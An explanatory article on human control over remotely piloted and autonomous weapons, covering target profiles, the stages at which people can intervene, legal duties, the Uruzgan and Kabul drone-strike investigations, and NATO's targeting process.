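# Human control in remotely piloted and automated weapons

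## At what points can a person control a weapon?

Human control over a weapon consists of the decisions people make about an attack: what to hit, where, when, and whether to call it off. When people make those decisions depends on the weapon. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft fly it over a data link, with nobody on board, and see a specific target on a screen before they release a missile at it. Sailors who lay a sea mine choose only a stretch of water and a kind of ship, and a ship that none of them has seen may set off the mine weeks after they leave.

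Armed forces have dealt with such differences for decades. The differences matter more now because governments, campaigners and engineers disagree about weapons that select targets on their own, including about how many older weapons already do so.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

The operator of a remotely piloted weapon sits somewhere else, sees through its sensors and fires over a link, but still decides on each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, note that the operators of the MQ-1 Predator, an American armed drone, firmly control its release of force. Critics have therefore objected to particular uses of such aircraft, above all targeted killings on other states' territory, and seldom to the aircraft as a weapon.

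Automated steps are those a machine carries out by preset rules after a person launches or activates it, such as holding a course or steering a bomb to a set of coordinates. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system also carries out the decisive steps of selecting and engaging targets without further action by a person. Selecting a target here means matching sensor readings to a stored pattern, and engaging it means applying force.

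A weapon does not have to be sophisticated or use artificial intelligence to count as autonomous under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The definition includes mines, but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that somebody has already defined. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses a similar test. Its category also includes weapons that an operator supervises, according to the passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so a gun that fires by itself is still autonomous if a sailor is ready to switch it off. States are negotiating their own wording in Geneva under a mandate that now covers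 2027 and 2028, as A News reported in November 2026.

A single weapon can combine human control and automation. An aircraft may fly to an area on autopilot while a person far away chooses the target and releases the missile, which then steers itself. Calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" because it can hold a course does not indicate who chose the target. The American directive therefore deals with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board.

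### Target profiles

A commander can direct force in two ways, according to *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that argues for "meaningful human control". One is to specify a place and a time. With guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs, a person judges that the target is at a certain spot and sends the munition there. The other is to specify a kind of thing. The commander releases a weapon within some area and period, and it applies force wherever its sensors register something that matches.

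A weapon's target profile describes what it will treat as a target. For many landmines the profile is a weight. An anti-personnel mine may go off when something presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine at more than 150 kg. Other weapons use the heat and shape of a tank, the sound of a vessel or the radar signature of a missile. A profile never matches the intended target exactly. A 10 kg threshold, for example, covers most children as well as soldiers. Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* calls profiles a simplification of reality, since a machine does not recognise a person as a person.

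Designers cannot solve this problem by adjusting the profile. A very narrow profile will make the weapon miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the stored pattern, while a crude one will make it hit other things too. A profile based on engine heat may work well enough in a desert where only tanks are moving, but lead the weapon to hit buses on a road they share with tanks. Whoever activates the weapon therefore has to know everything the profile covers, including things nobody meant to attack.

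### The sequence of control points

People can shape an attack at seven points, roughly in this order.

1. Design and testing. Officials set the requirements, engineers fix what the weapon can do, and testers and lawyers examine it before the armed forces adopt it.
2. Programming of the target profile. The designer of a simple mine settles this for good with a spring. With more flexible weapons, staff may adjust the profile while they plan a mission.
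3. Choice of a target or an area. A planner or operator picks an individual object, a set of coordinates, or a zone in which the weapon may search.
4. Activation. Somebody launches the weapon or switches it into a mode in which it can attack.
5. Supervision. An operator watches the weapon and its surroundings, if a link and the available time allow it.
6. Abort. The operator vetoes a strike, diverts the weapon or shuts it down.
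7. Assessment. Staff find out what the weapon hit and change the profile, the rules or the training for the next use.

These points are not equally important. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describe a similar sequence, from early research to the review after use. They object to the habit of treating the stages as interchangeable. Careful design cannot replace a judgement about a specific attack, because the designer does not know who will be near the target when the attack happens.

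Every weapon goes through design, and armed forces can assess the results of any strike. Weapons differ in the points of control between these two stages, as six common types illustrate.

| System | Target profile | Target or area | Activation | Supervision and abort | Loop label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Not needed | Crew picks a specific target in flight | Crew releases a weapon at that target | Crew watches throughout and can withhold release | In |
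| GPS-guided bomb | Not needed | Planner or crew sets coordinates | Crew releases the bomb | Crew can withhold release; the bomb then steers to the coordinates | In |
| Sea mine | Sensor readings that stand for a ship | Commander picks the waters | Crew lays and arms the mine | Normally none over a single explosion | Out |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Radar emissions | Planner draws a search area | Crew launches it to search | Varies by model | Out or on |
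| Ship's close-in gun | Radar data typical of an incoming missile | Space around the ship | Crew switches on automatic fire | Crew watches and can stop the gun | On |
| Drone with terminal guidance | May help to track the chosen target | Operator picks a target on video | Operator hands over for the final dive | Ends at the handover or when the link fails | In, until the handover |

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its successor, the Harpy NG, which can patrol a preset area for several hours. A drone with terminal guidance may look much the same from the ground, but a person has chosen its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*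 gives the Switchblade 600, an American munition, as an example. Operators largely piloted its earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, though the guidance system could keep pursuing a selected target if the link to the operator dropped.

### In, on and out of the loop

The labels in the last column are the common shorthand. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves, and on the loop when it will attack unless that person stops it. Out of the loop means that nobody has any part in the attack after activation. (Engineers also use "out of the loop" for a supervisor who has lost track of events and cannot catch up in time to act, which is a different matter.)

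Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that is finer than this shorthand. At the first level, a person finds the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, software picks one target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, software picks the target and attacks, but a person can override it. At the fifth, software does both within a mission that people defined beforehand. "In the loop" covers very different jobs, from searching for a target to answering yes or no to a prompt. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the operator approves targets without scrutiny, the weapon is in effect autonomous, even though it appears to be remotely controlled.

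The labels also don't distinguish what a weapon can do from what its owner permits. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security recounts a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target. The drone is therefore designed for an operator on the loop but used with one in the loop. A change of policy could put the operator back on the loop with the same hardware, and an outside observer would have trouble noticing.

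The largest omission from the label "out of the loop" is everything that happens before activation. The label applies both to a mine that stays live for years and to a munition that searches a small patch of open sea for one type of military radar and switches itself off after an hour. The people who used the munition knew far more about what it would hit than the people who laid the mine.

### Why the legal duties fall on people

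International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three main duties for anyone who attacks. Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It also protects wounded or surrendering soldiers. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the expected harm too great.

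States and armed groups can act only through people, so the law places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and holds them responsible for the result. The duties also require people in practice, because none of them can be reduced to a measurement. A house may be a lawful target while enemy troops are firing from it and stop being one when they leave, though its shape and temperature have hardly changed. Nor is there a unit for measuring excessive harm. A machine can count vehicles or estimate a blast radius, but a person still has to decide whether those numbers justify the strike.

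The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects something. The ICRC says it begins at activation, arguing that people must make the legal assessment and, with an autonomous weapon, can only be sure of making it before then. On this view, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC thinks people can do that only under tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

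### Three kinds of control measure

Boulanin and colleagues sort those limits into three kinds. At the 2019 workshop behind their report, some experts thought that better technology would one day allow weapons to work lawfully with less control by the user, while others held that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. But both groups accepted the same three measures as a minimum, so the scheme has more standing than if it reflected only the preferences of Boulanin and colleagues.

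Limits on the weapon cover the types of target, the area and duration of its search, the number and power of its munitions, and fail-safe rules such as self-destruction outside a set boundary. These limits work best when the targets are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. A bridge is harder because only its use or location can make it a lawful target, and that status can change while the weapon is in the air.

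People can control a weapon's environment to keep out anyone or anything it should not hit. Navies declare exclusion zones, air defence crews warn off civilian aircraft by radio, and armies mark and fence minefields. Such measures can be weak. Fences did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning them.

The remaining kind is the user's ability to supervise and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues write that people directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons, but their own account of landmines contradicts this, and the ICRC's later "almost all" is the safer wording. Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. A formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which the report cites, puts the number of humans at

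N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1,

where the extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. Anduril, by contrast, advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". The formula is a rule of thumb and armed forces may find ways around it, but the gap is wide.

A supervisor who is present may still fail to supervise because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A veto is also of little use if the gun fires before the supervisor can read and understand the screen.

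The three kinds of measure can partly compensate for one another. A weapon that attacks only objects might not need live supervision in a few narrow settings, if its profile is tight and the area has no civilians. For weapons aimed at people, Boulanin and colleagues think a human supervisor or direct remote control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, since a soldier can surrender at any moment. Supervision is also the easiest measure for an enemy to remove, because jamming the link can end both supervision and the ability to abort. The weapon then operates within the limits people set before launch.

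## Who decides a strike by a remotely piloted aircraft?

A remotely piloted aircraft gives people more chances to intervene than any other weapon in the table above, but the crew share the decision to strike with analysts, lawyers, controllers and commanders, often in different countries. A pilot who fires a missile from a Predator or its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, has rarely decided alone that the people on the screen are enemies.

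### Who does what during a strike

A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator points its cameras, both from a ground station. Jones (2021), who spoke to two drone operators for *‘People’s Lives Are in Your Hands’*, reports that an analyst who receives the video asks the crew for a closer or wider view, or tells them to follow a particular moped. Other people become involved when a strike is possible.

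| Person | What this person decides | What this person cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Where to fly, and whether to release a weapon after clearance | Whether the target is hostile |
| Sensor operator | Where to point the cameras and the laser | Whether to fire |
| Video analyst | How to describe the people and objects on the screen | What others do with the description |
| Ground controller | When an aircraft supporting troops may attack | Who is in a vehicle that only the aircraft can see |
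| Legal adviser | What advice to give on the law and the rules | Whether the strike goes ahead |
| Commander | Whether the target is hostile and the strike goes ahead | Whether the reports are accurate |

A strike starts with tasking, when a headquarters assigns the aircraft to a unit, an area or a person of interest. For a planned strike, staff will already have completed most of the targeting process, the military's procedure for choosing and checking targets. Other strikes follow a call for help from troops or a warning of an imminent attack, and there is much less time for checks.

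Surveillance comes next and can last from minutes to months. The analysts and crew describe what they see, and the commander decides whether their descriptions, combined with intercepted calls and other intelligence, identify a lawful target. Someone also has to estimate the harm to civilians by counting the people in view and considering who may be indoors, then choose the weapon and timing accordingly. A legal adviser, if the operations centre has one, checks the proposed strike against the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. The commander then approves or refuses the strike. If the aircraft is supporting troops, a ground controller usually gives the final clearance by radio.

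The crew still have some control after the pilot releases the missile. The usual missile, the Hellfire, steers towards laser light reflected from the target, so the sensor operator has to keep the laser on the target until impact. The flight may take up to about half a minute. If a child walks into view, the sensor operator can move the laser to empty ground, as long as the missile still has time to turn. The aircraft then stays overhead while analysts assess the damage, largely from the same video.

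### Delay, lost links and automation

Crews in the United States control aircraft on the other side of the world by satellite, which delays both the picture and the response. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up. The video has to travel up to it and down again, and so does the crew's command, so the shortest possible delay between an event and the aircraft's response to it is roughly

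4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.5 seconds.

Encoding, encryption and ground cables usually bring the total delay to between one and two seconds, not counting the crew's reaction time. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters when a crew are watching a parked vehicle, but it makes landing an aircraft by hand dangerous. The US Air Force has therefore traditionally split each flight between two crews. A launch and recovery crew near the runway handle take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a mission crew, often in Nevada, control the aircraft by satellite in between. Automatic take-off and landing on newer Reapers has made the local crew less necessary.

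Software also holds the aircraft's height and course, flies it along a set route and can keep the camera on a moving object. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route the crew loaded earlier, typically to a holding area where they can try to reconnect or a local crew can take over by radio. It does not look for targets or release weapons during this time. Jamming a Predator's link therefore prevents further attacks by that aircraft, whereas a jammed loitering munition may still strike by itself. Jamming may not stop a missile that the Predator has already fired, and the crew can no longer move the laser that guides it.

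People, not this automation, selected the targets in the two best-documented mistakes, in Uruzgan and Kabul. They had working links to the aircraft and hours of video.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Early that morning a US Special Forces team flew into western Uruzgan, in Afghanistan, with Afghan soldiers and police. They planned to cordon off and search an area in daylight, with support from a Predator and an AC-130 gunship. While they waited for sunrise, they received intelligence that enemy forces were about to attack. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, describes what happened next.

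The Predator crew saw two SUVs driving south towards the team, assumed they carried enemy fighters, and watched them for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 km from the American troops. A pickup truck joined them. The ground force commander still believed the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank him. Driving away did not remove the suspicion, because a flanking move can explain almost any route.

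Trained imagery analysts were studying the same video at another site. Their descriptions often differed from those the Predator crew gave the ground force, and were less aggressive overall. The analysts could not communicate directly with the ground force, so their observations had to go through the crew. The ground force did not know that the analysts had reported children to the crew.

The gunship was meanwhile running short of fuel. At 05:31 its commander warned that he could stay only five more minutes unless he had something to shoot at, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory. In the end, two-seat OH-58 helicopters attacked, firing Hellfire missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individuals. When the pilots saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, they stopped firing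 and radioed that they might have hit civilians. More than 30 civilians had been travelling in the three vehicles. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

Several people could have prevented the attack. The ground force commander could have waited, since he had little reason to hurry once the vehicles were 12 km away. The Predator crew could have passed on the analysts' doubts in full. Officers at the command posts above the ground commander could have challenged his assessment of the convoy. The helicopter pilots stopped the attack, but only after they had fired on people whom others had identified as hostile.

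Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed both the crew and the command posts. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop over several hours, but also cited his poor understanding of who was in the vehicles and where they were going. The drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* recounts that these signs included two children whom observers had seen among the vehicles. Poorly run command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. In its own statement, the US Air Force (2010) described wider failings, from the ground units and operations centres to the drone crew, and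 also cited differences in experience.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and US forces, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew and write better guidance on using such aircraft. Most of his other orders concerned training, including standard terminology for stressful operations. A sharper picture would not have fixed the main problem, because the camera had shown enough for trained analysts to report children.

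### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike came three days after a bombing at the airport, where American forces were evacuating people from Afghanistan. The bombing had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 civilians, and commanders expected another. General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, and that some of it conflicted (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

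A strike cell in Qatar used as many as six Reapers to watch a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived there at 08:52. A reader can use McKenzie's account of the day to separate what the cell saw from how its members interpreted it.

| Time | What the strike cell saw | What its members inferred or knew from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him | The compound belonged to ISIS-K planners |
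| 09:35 | The car reached another compound, and three men went in | Nobody had identified it as an aid organisation's office |
| About 11:20 | Men unloaded bags and jugs, then drove off | An intelligence report had an ISIS-K leader delivering supplies |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men loaded the boot | The load was explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backed into a courtyard 3 km from the airport | It could reach the airport in moments |
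| 16:53 | A Hellfire hit the car, and a large fireball followed | The car had contained explosives |

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation, and the jugs held water. The strike killed him and nine others. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) lists the dead by name, and three were two or three years old. The fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

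Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken a direct part in the strike. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, Said explained in a briefing reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team took notice when a computer bag was handed over at a suspected ISIS-K address, because the airport bomber had used one.

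McKenzie and Said disagreed about what went wrong. McKenzie said the intelligence on this car was plainly wrong, though he maintained that the first compound was an ISIS-K site and that militants had fired rockets from it the next day. Said thought the intelligence was probably correct and the mistake was in matching it to a specific house and car. He also said in The Intercept (2021) that the team never tracked the Corolla the intelligence described. If Said is right, checking more carefully whether this was the right car would have helped more than adding sources.

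The strike cell's commander had the main authority to stop the strike. The military withheld the commander's name, rank and unit but said the officer had carried out drone strikes in several theatres, according to the NZ Herald. The teams operating the aircraft could have raised doubts, but they could add context only by typing into a secure chat. Anyone watching the video could also have spoken up about a child who appeared in the compound two minutes before launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that nobody noticed the child at the time.

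The team had followed the car for eight hours, but the car had been in Ahmadi's courtyard for only about two minutes when the missile hit, so the team had little time to observe the courtyard. To protect bystanders, the cell's members waited for the car to stop and set the missile to explode inside it. They then reported only two adult men present. A later review of the footage found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound.

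The assessment after the strike also began badly. Six of nine witnesses in the command's inquiry learned almost immediately that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. In its first public statement, the command said that it was assessing the possibility of civilian casualties but had no indication of any. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, still called the strike "righteous" on 1 September. McKenzie did not admit the mistake until 17 September.

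Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations and a review of how teams check for civilians. The two commanders who then reviewed his report made no recommendations on accountability, according to Hadley's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* (2021).

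### Do long observation and many reviewers help?

In principle a remote crew should judge better than soldiers under fire, because nobody is shooting at the crew, they can wait, and colleagues can check the same picture. A Reaper can stay up for 12 to 14 hours, and one aircraft can replace another, so analysts can learn what a normal day at a house looks like before they judge an unusual one. This is called establishing a pattern of life. One operator told Jones that crews watch some targets for weeks or months, and that eight hours isn't long.

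McKenzie insisted that Kabul was "not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours, but said in the same briefing that they lacked "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both can be true, because the team learned a great deal about the car's movements that day but had no ordinary day to compare them with.

The better evidence for patient observation comes from NATO's changes in Afghanistan from 2009. Commanders put more effort into learning people's daily routines, planned around the risk to civilians and positioned troops so that they would need fewer heavy weapons. The international forces caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to missions or troop safety. CNA attributes much of the improvement to operators having fewer decisions to make under immediate pressure. Commanders also changed guidance, training and tactics, so it is unclear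 from the figures how much the longer observation contributed.

Being close to the target does not guarantee accuracy either. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post that had been attacked every day the previous week saw four people on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging, one of them with what looked like a weapon. The soldiers attacked, killing a girl and wounding four others aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. Such misidentifications, by both soldiers on the ground and aircrews, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

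The argument against remote judgement is that extra hours of video don't help if everyone starts from the same assumption. Each hour in Kabul brought another stop or load that seemed to fit that assumption. In remarks carried by the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike*, Said described how this problem grows when a team has to track many threats at once: "you're trying to interpret things the best you can, and you don't have time." A camera also shows only what it is pointed at. It can follow a car all day without showing who lives at the next stop, and the team in Qatar had no intelligence from people on the ground to fill that gap.

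Additional reviewers help only if they can disagree and be heard. In the Uruzgan strike, the analysts saw more accurately than the crew but had to communicate through the crew. In the Kabul strike, the support teams communicated through a chat window. In both cases, each person could reasonably assume that someone else had checked the crucial point. In Uruzgan, the ground commander relied on the crew's description, and the helicopter pilots relied on the commander's judgement. Divided responsibility also makes it harder to hold anyone answerable afterwards, although people were reprimanded after Uruzgan.

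Legal review does not fill this gap, because a lawyer who receives a wrong description of the situation will give sound legal advice that does not fit the facts. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) uses the Uruzgan attack to challenge governments' claims that the law of armed conflict protects civilians well enough. The Kabul strike supports this challenge, because an official investigator found that it had broken no law and that its target had posed no risk to US forces.

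Said urged people not to generalise from Kabul because it was an urgent strike in self-defence. McKenzie likewise said that later strikes in Afghanistan would allow longer observation and would probably have to meet a higher standard than the "reasonable certainty" behind this one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues, however, that the errors raise questions about the programme's basic methods. The disagreement depends partly on which errors are considered. The shortage of time was particular to that week, but matching a report to the wrong car, or missing people whom the camera had not been following, could happen in any strike that relies on the same kind of evidence.

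### What the casualty data can and can't show

Larry Lewis, who had access to military records, found in a 2013 military study that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. CNA, which summarises the study, blames the way forces used drones more than the aircraft themselves. It says that the command structure was complex, information did not pass freely between units, and confidence in good cameras and precise missiles had led units to accept inadequate procedures.

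That explanation is plausible, and it fits Uruzgan closely. But CNA also notes that the result comes from a specific period and operational context. Commanders did not assign missions to drones and crewed jets at random, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of remote control from differences in targets, terrain, rules and training. The incident rate also doesn't measure how many people died in each incident.

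Classifying strikes by the aircraft that fired can also obscure whose information led to them. Helicopters fired the missiles in Uruzgan, so the attack would be counted as one by crewed aircraft, though the investigators traced it largely to a drone crew's reports. A drone crew may also fire on the word of troops who have misread the scene, and that would be counted as a drone strike.

Rules of engagement can matter as much as the type of aircraft. Brown University's Costs of War project, which Jones cites, found that the number of civilians killed by airstrikes in Afghanistan rose by 330% after the United States relaxed its rules of engagement in 2017. The United States and its allies also carried out more strikes in those years to put pressure on the Taliban during negotiations, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of looser rules from that of heavier bombing. It also covers both crewed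 aircraft and drones.

All such figures depend on someone finding out who died. Journalists could reach the house in Kabul quickly, but many other strikes hit places that neither reporters nor investigators can visit. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) recommended that the US-led task force against Islamic State review every civilian casualty report it had closed after December 2019. The task force's officers said they had done so and had taken corrective action. Studies of drone crews do not supply the missing information, because psychologists have mostly examined the crews' stress and trauma rather than how often they identify people correctly.

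### Practice since Kabul

In August 2022, the Pentagon took up several of the lessons in an action plan on civilian harm, which included measures against misidentification and cognitive bias and a new centre to study the protection of civilians. It followed this with a binding instruction to the armed forces in December 2023. But in early 2025, American news organisations reported that Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, had given commanders more freedom to approve strikes outside conventional battlefields and that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices behind the plan.

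The aircraft's basic crew of a pilot and a sensor operator has changed much less than the rules on who may approve a strike. The analyst's work is changing faster. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which CNA described in 2018, uses artificial intelligence to help identify targets in drone video, so software may now mark an object before an analyst has looked at it. CNA warned that these suggestions could lead to automation bias, which researchers have tested in experiments.

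## What is settled before a weapon is launched?

The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul attacked vehicles that they had first seen that day. In many other strikes, staff choose the target weeks or months ahead, and the person who releases the weapon knows the target only from a folder and a set of coordinates. Some weapons cannot be recalled after launch, so people have to make every decision about those attacks beforehand.

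### NATO's six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the targeting process into six phases. Staff often work on several at once and return to earlier ones when circumstances change. An invented example of a target is a walled compound that an enemy brigade uses as its headquarters.

Governments set limits before the phases begin. The North Atlantic Council, on which every NATO member has a representative, decides whether to intervene and approves "target sets", broad categories such as air defences, supply depots or military leadership. According to *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), a legal study published by a NATO command, a commander who wants to strike something outside these sets has to ask the council first.

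In phase 1, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, uses the council's guidance to decide what the force should achieve, in what circumstances and within what limits, including limits on harm to civilians. For the compound, the objective might be to stop the brigade from coordinating its units during the first week.

Phase 2, target development, is one of the longest phases. Analysts study how the enemy's forces work as a system and which parts they depend on. They then gather information about each candidate target. For the compound, this includes where it is, who works there and what stands next to it. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, checks that the target serves the objectives, that the sources are credible and that an attack would be lawful. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that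 endangers civilians least. The board can put the compound on the list of valid targets or on a restricted list, for instance with a ban on attacking it by day. Protected places such as working hospitals go on a no-strike list.

In an older step called "vetting", staff checked that the intelligence behind a target was correct. The 2021 text no longer mentions this step because NATO regards it as the responsibility of individual countries, but intelligence staff still carry out what NATO calls quality control.

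In phase 3, specialists work out how to achieve the desired effect on the compound. They may recommend a bomb, jamming or a cyber operation. If they recommend a bomb, they calculate which type and how many to use, and estimate the collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). They might find that a smaller bomb would spare the house next door. Roorda proposes that staff also use this phase to assess weapons that find their own targets, and reject them for any target against which the weapons could not meet the legal standards.

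In phase 4, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets and assigns each one to air, land, naval or special forces, along with any restrictions. In phase 5, the assigned unit repeats much of the earlier work in finer detail, including the direction of attack and the daily movements of nearby civilians, and then carries out the strike. Nobody fires a weapon before this phase. In phase 6, staff assess whether the strike had the intended effect and whom it harmed, and their findings shape the next round of objectives.

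NATO calls the full procedure deliberate targeting. If a target turns up too late for it, staff use dynamic targeting, which compresses the same steps, usually into the current 24 hours.

Member states don't all apply the doctrine the same way. The United States, which has since revised its own doctrine, entered ten reservations to the 2021 text. In one, it rejects the rule that planners who are in doubt must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house, is not contributing to military action. An American planner and one from another member state could therefore go through the same six phases and treat the same doubtful building differently.

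### Who selects the target?

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) looked for target selection in the staff work done before launch, whereas people who debate autonomous weapons usually look for it inside the weapon, at the moment when its sensors match something. She studied doctrine, took part in targeting courses and wargames, observed exercises, and interviewed or spoke informally with more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, weapons specialists, operators, legal advisers and commanders.

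Ekelhof found that target selection has several phases. The council narrows the choice with its target sets, analysts propose candidates within them, other staff validate and rank these, and the commander decides which ones go on the final list. Much of this happens before anyone considers a particular weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of targeting. Ekelhof doesn't vouch for the figure, which would be hard to measure, but it suggests that practitioners think intelligence staff do most of the work.

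A program that decides which images an analyst sees, or labels an object in them as a weapon, can affect who ends up on the target list even though it isn't part of a weapon itself. Ekelhof thinks such software may influence an attack more than the automation in a missile does, and that the debate has largely overlooked it.

She had access that outsiders rarely get, but the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, and the defence ministry cleared the information for release. Her interviewees were describing their own profession, and she does not count how often they listed the wrong target. She also leaves out self-defence, in which forces have no time for an elaborate process.

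Forces can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, which is a serious weakness of the process. Ekelhof writes that NATO members learned this in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and early in the campaign against Islamic State. One reason is that analysing an enemy's forces can take many months, and governments find it politically awkward to begin while still at peace with that country. Once the prepared targets are gone, staff mostly react to whatever turns up, so the full six-phase procedure may describe the opening of an air campaign better than the months that follow.

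Approved targets also go out of date. In one of Ekelhof's examples, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre but move out a week later, and local people start to return. Even if an analyst had identified the command centre correctly, the target list would then include a civilian building.

### A pilot who cannot see the target

Ekelhof later worked through a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that gives her own views, not the organisation's. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. The aircraft carries JDAMs, a type of GPS-guided bomb.

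Before take-off, the pilot receives a package describing the target compound and giving its coordinates, the exact aim point, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. It also contains a collateral damage estimate, which rates the risk to civilians as low if the pilot takes certain precautions.

The pilot then goes through the steps aircrews call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it. Fixing it normally means using the aircraft's sensors to confirm that it is the right object, but clouds hide it, so the pilot relies on the coordinates and the staff who validated them. Tracking takes no effort, since a building doesn't move. The "target" step covers the legal and collateral damage checks, which staff completed before the flight. Because the risk to civilians is so low, the pilot may not have to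 radio for permission.

A computer indicates the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself down. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report little more than that the bomb hit. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target compound or analyse the law at any point during the mission.

Article 36 has argued, in a passage Ekelhof quotes, that pressing a fire button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The pilot comes close to this description, but knows from the briefing what the bomb should hit and can still decline to release it. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control", since many people made the decisions that the pilot did not. Others dispute whether such planning counts as control.

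The mission is a constructed example that draws on her interviews. Its conditions are favorable for planners because the compound does not move, few civilians are nearby, and staff have had time to study it. But if a family took shelter there an hour before the strike, neither the pilot nor the bomb's guidance system would detect them. Somebody watching the site by other means, perhaps through a drone below the clouds, would have to notice the family and alert the pilot before the release.

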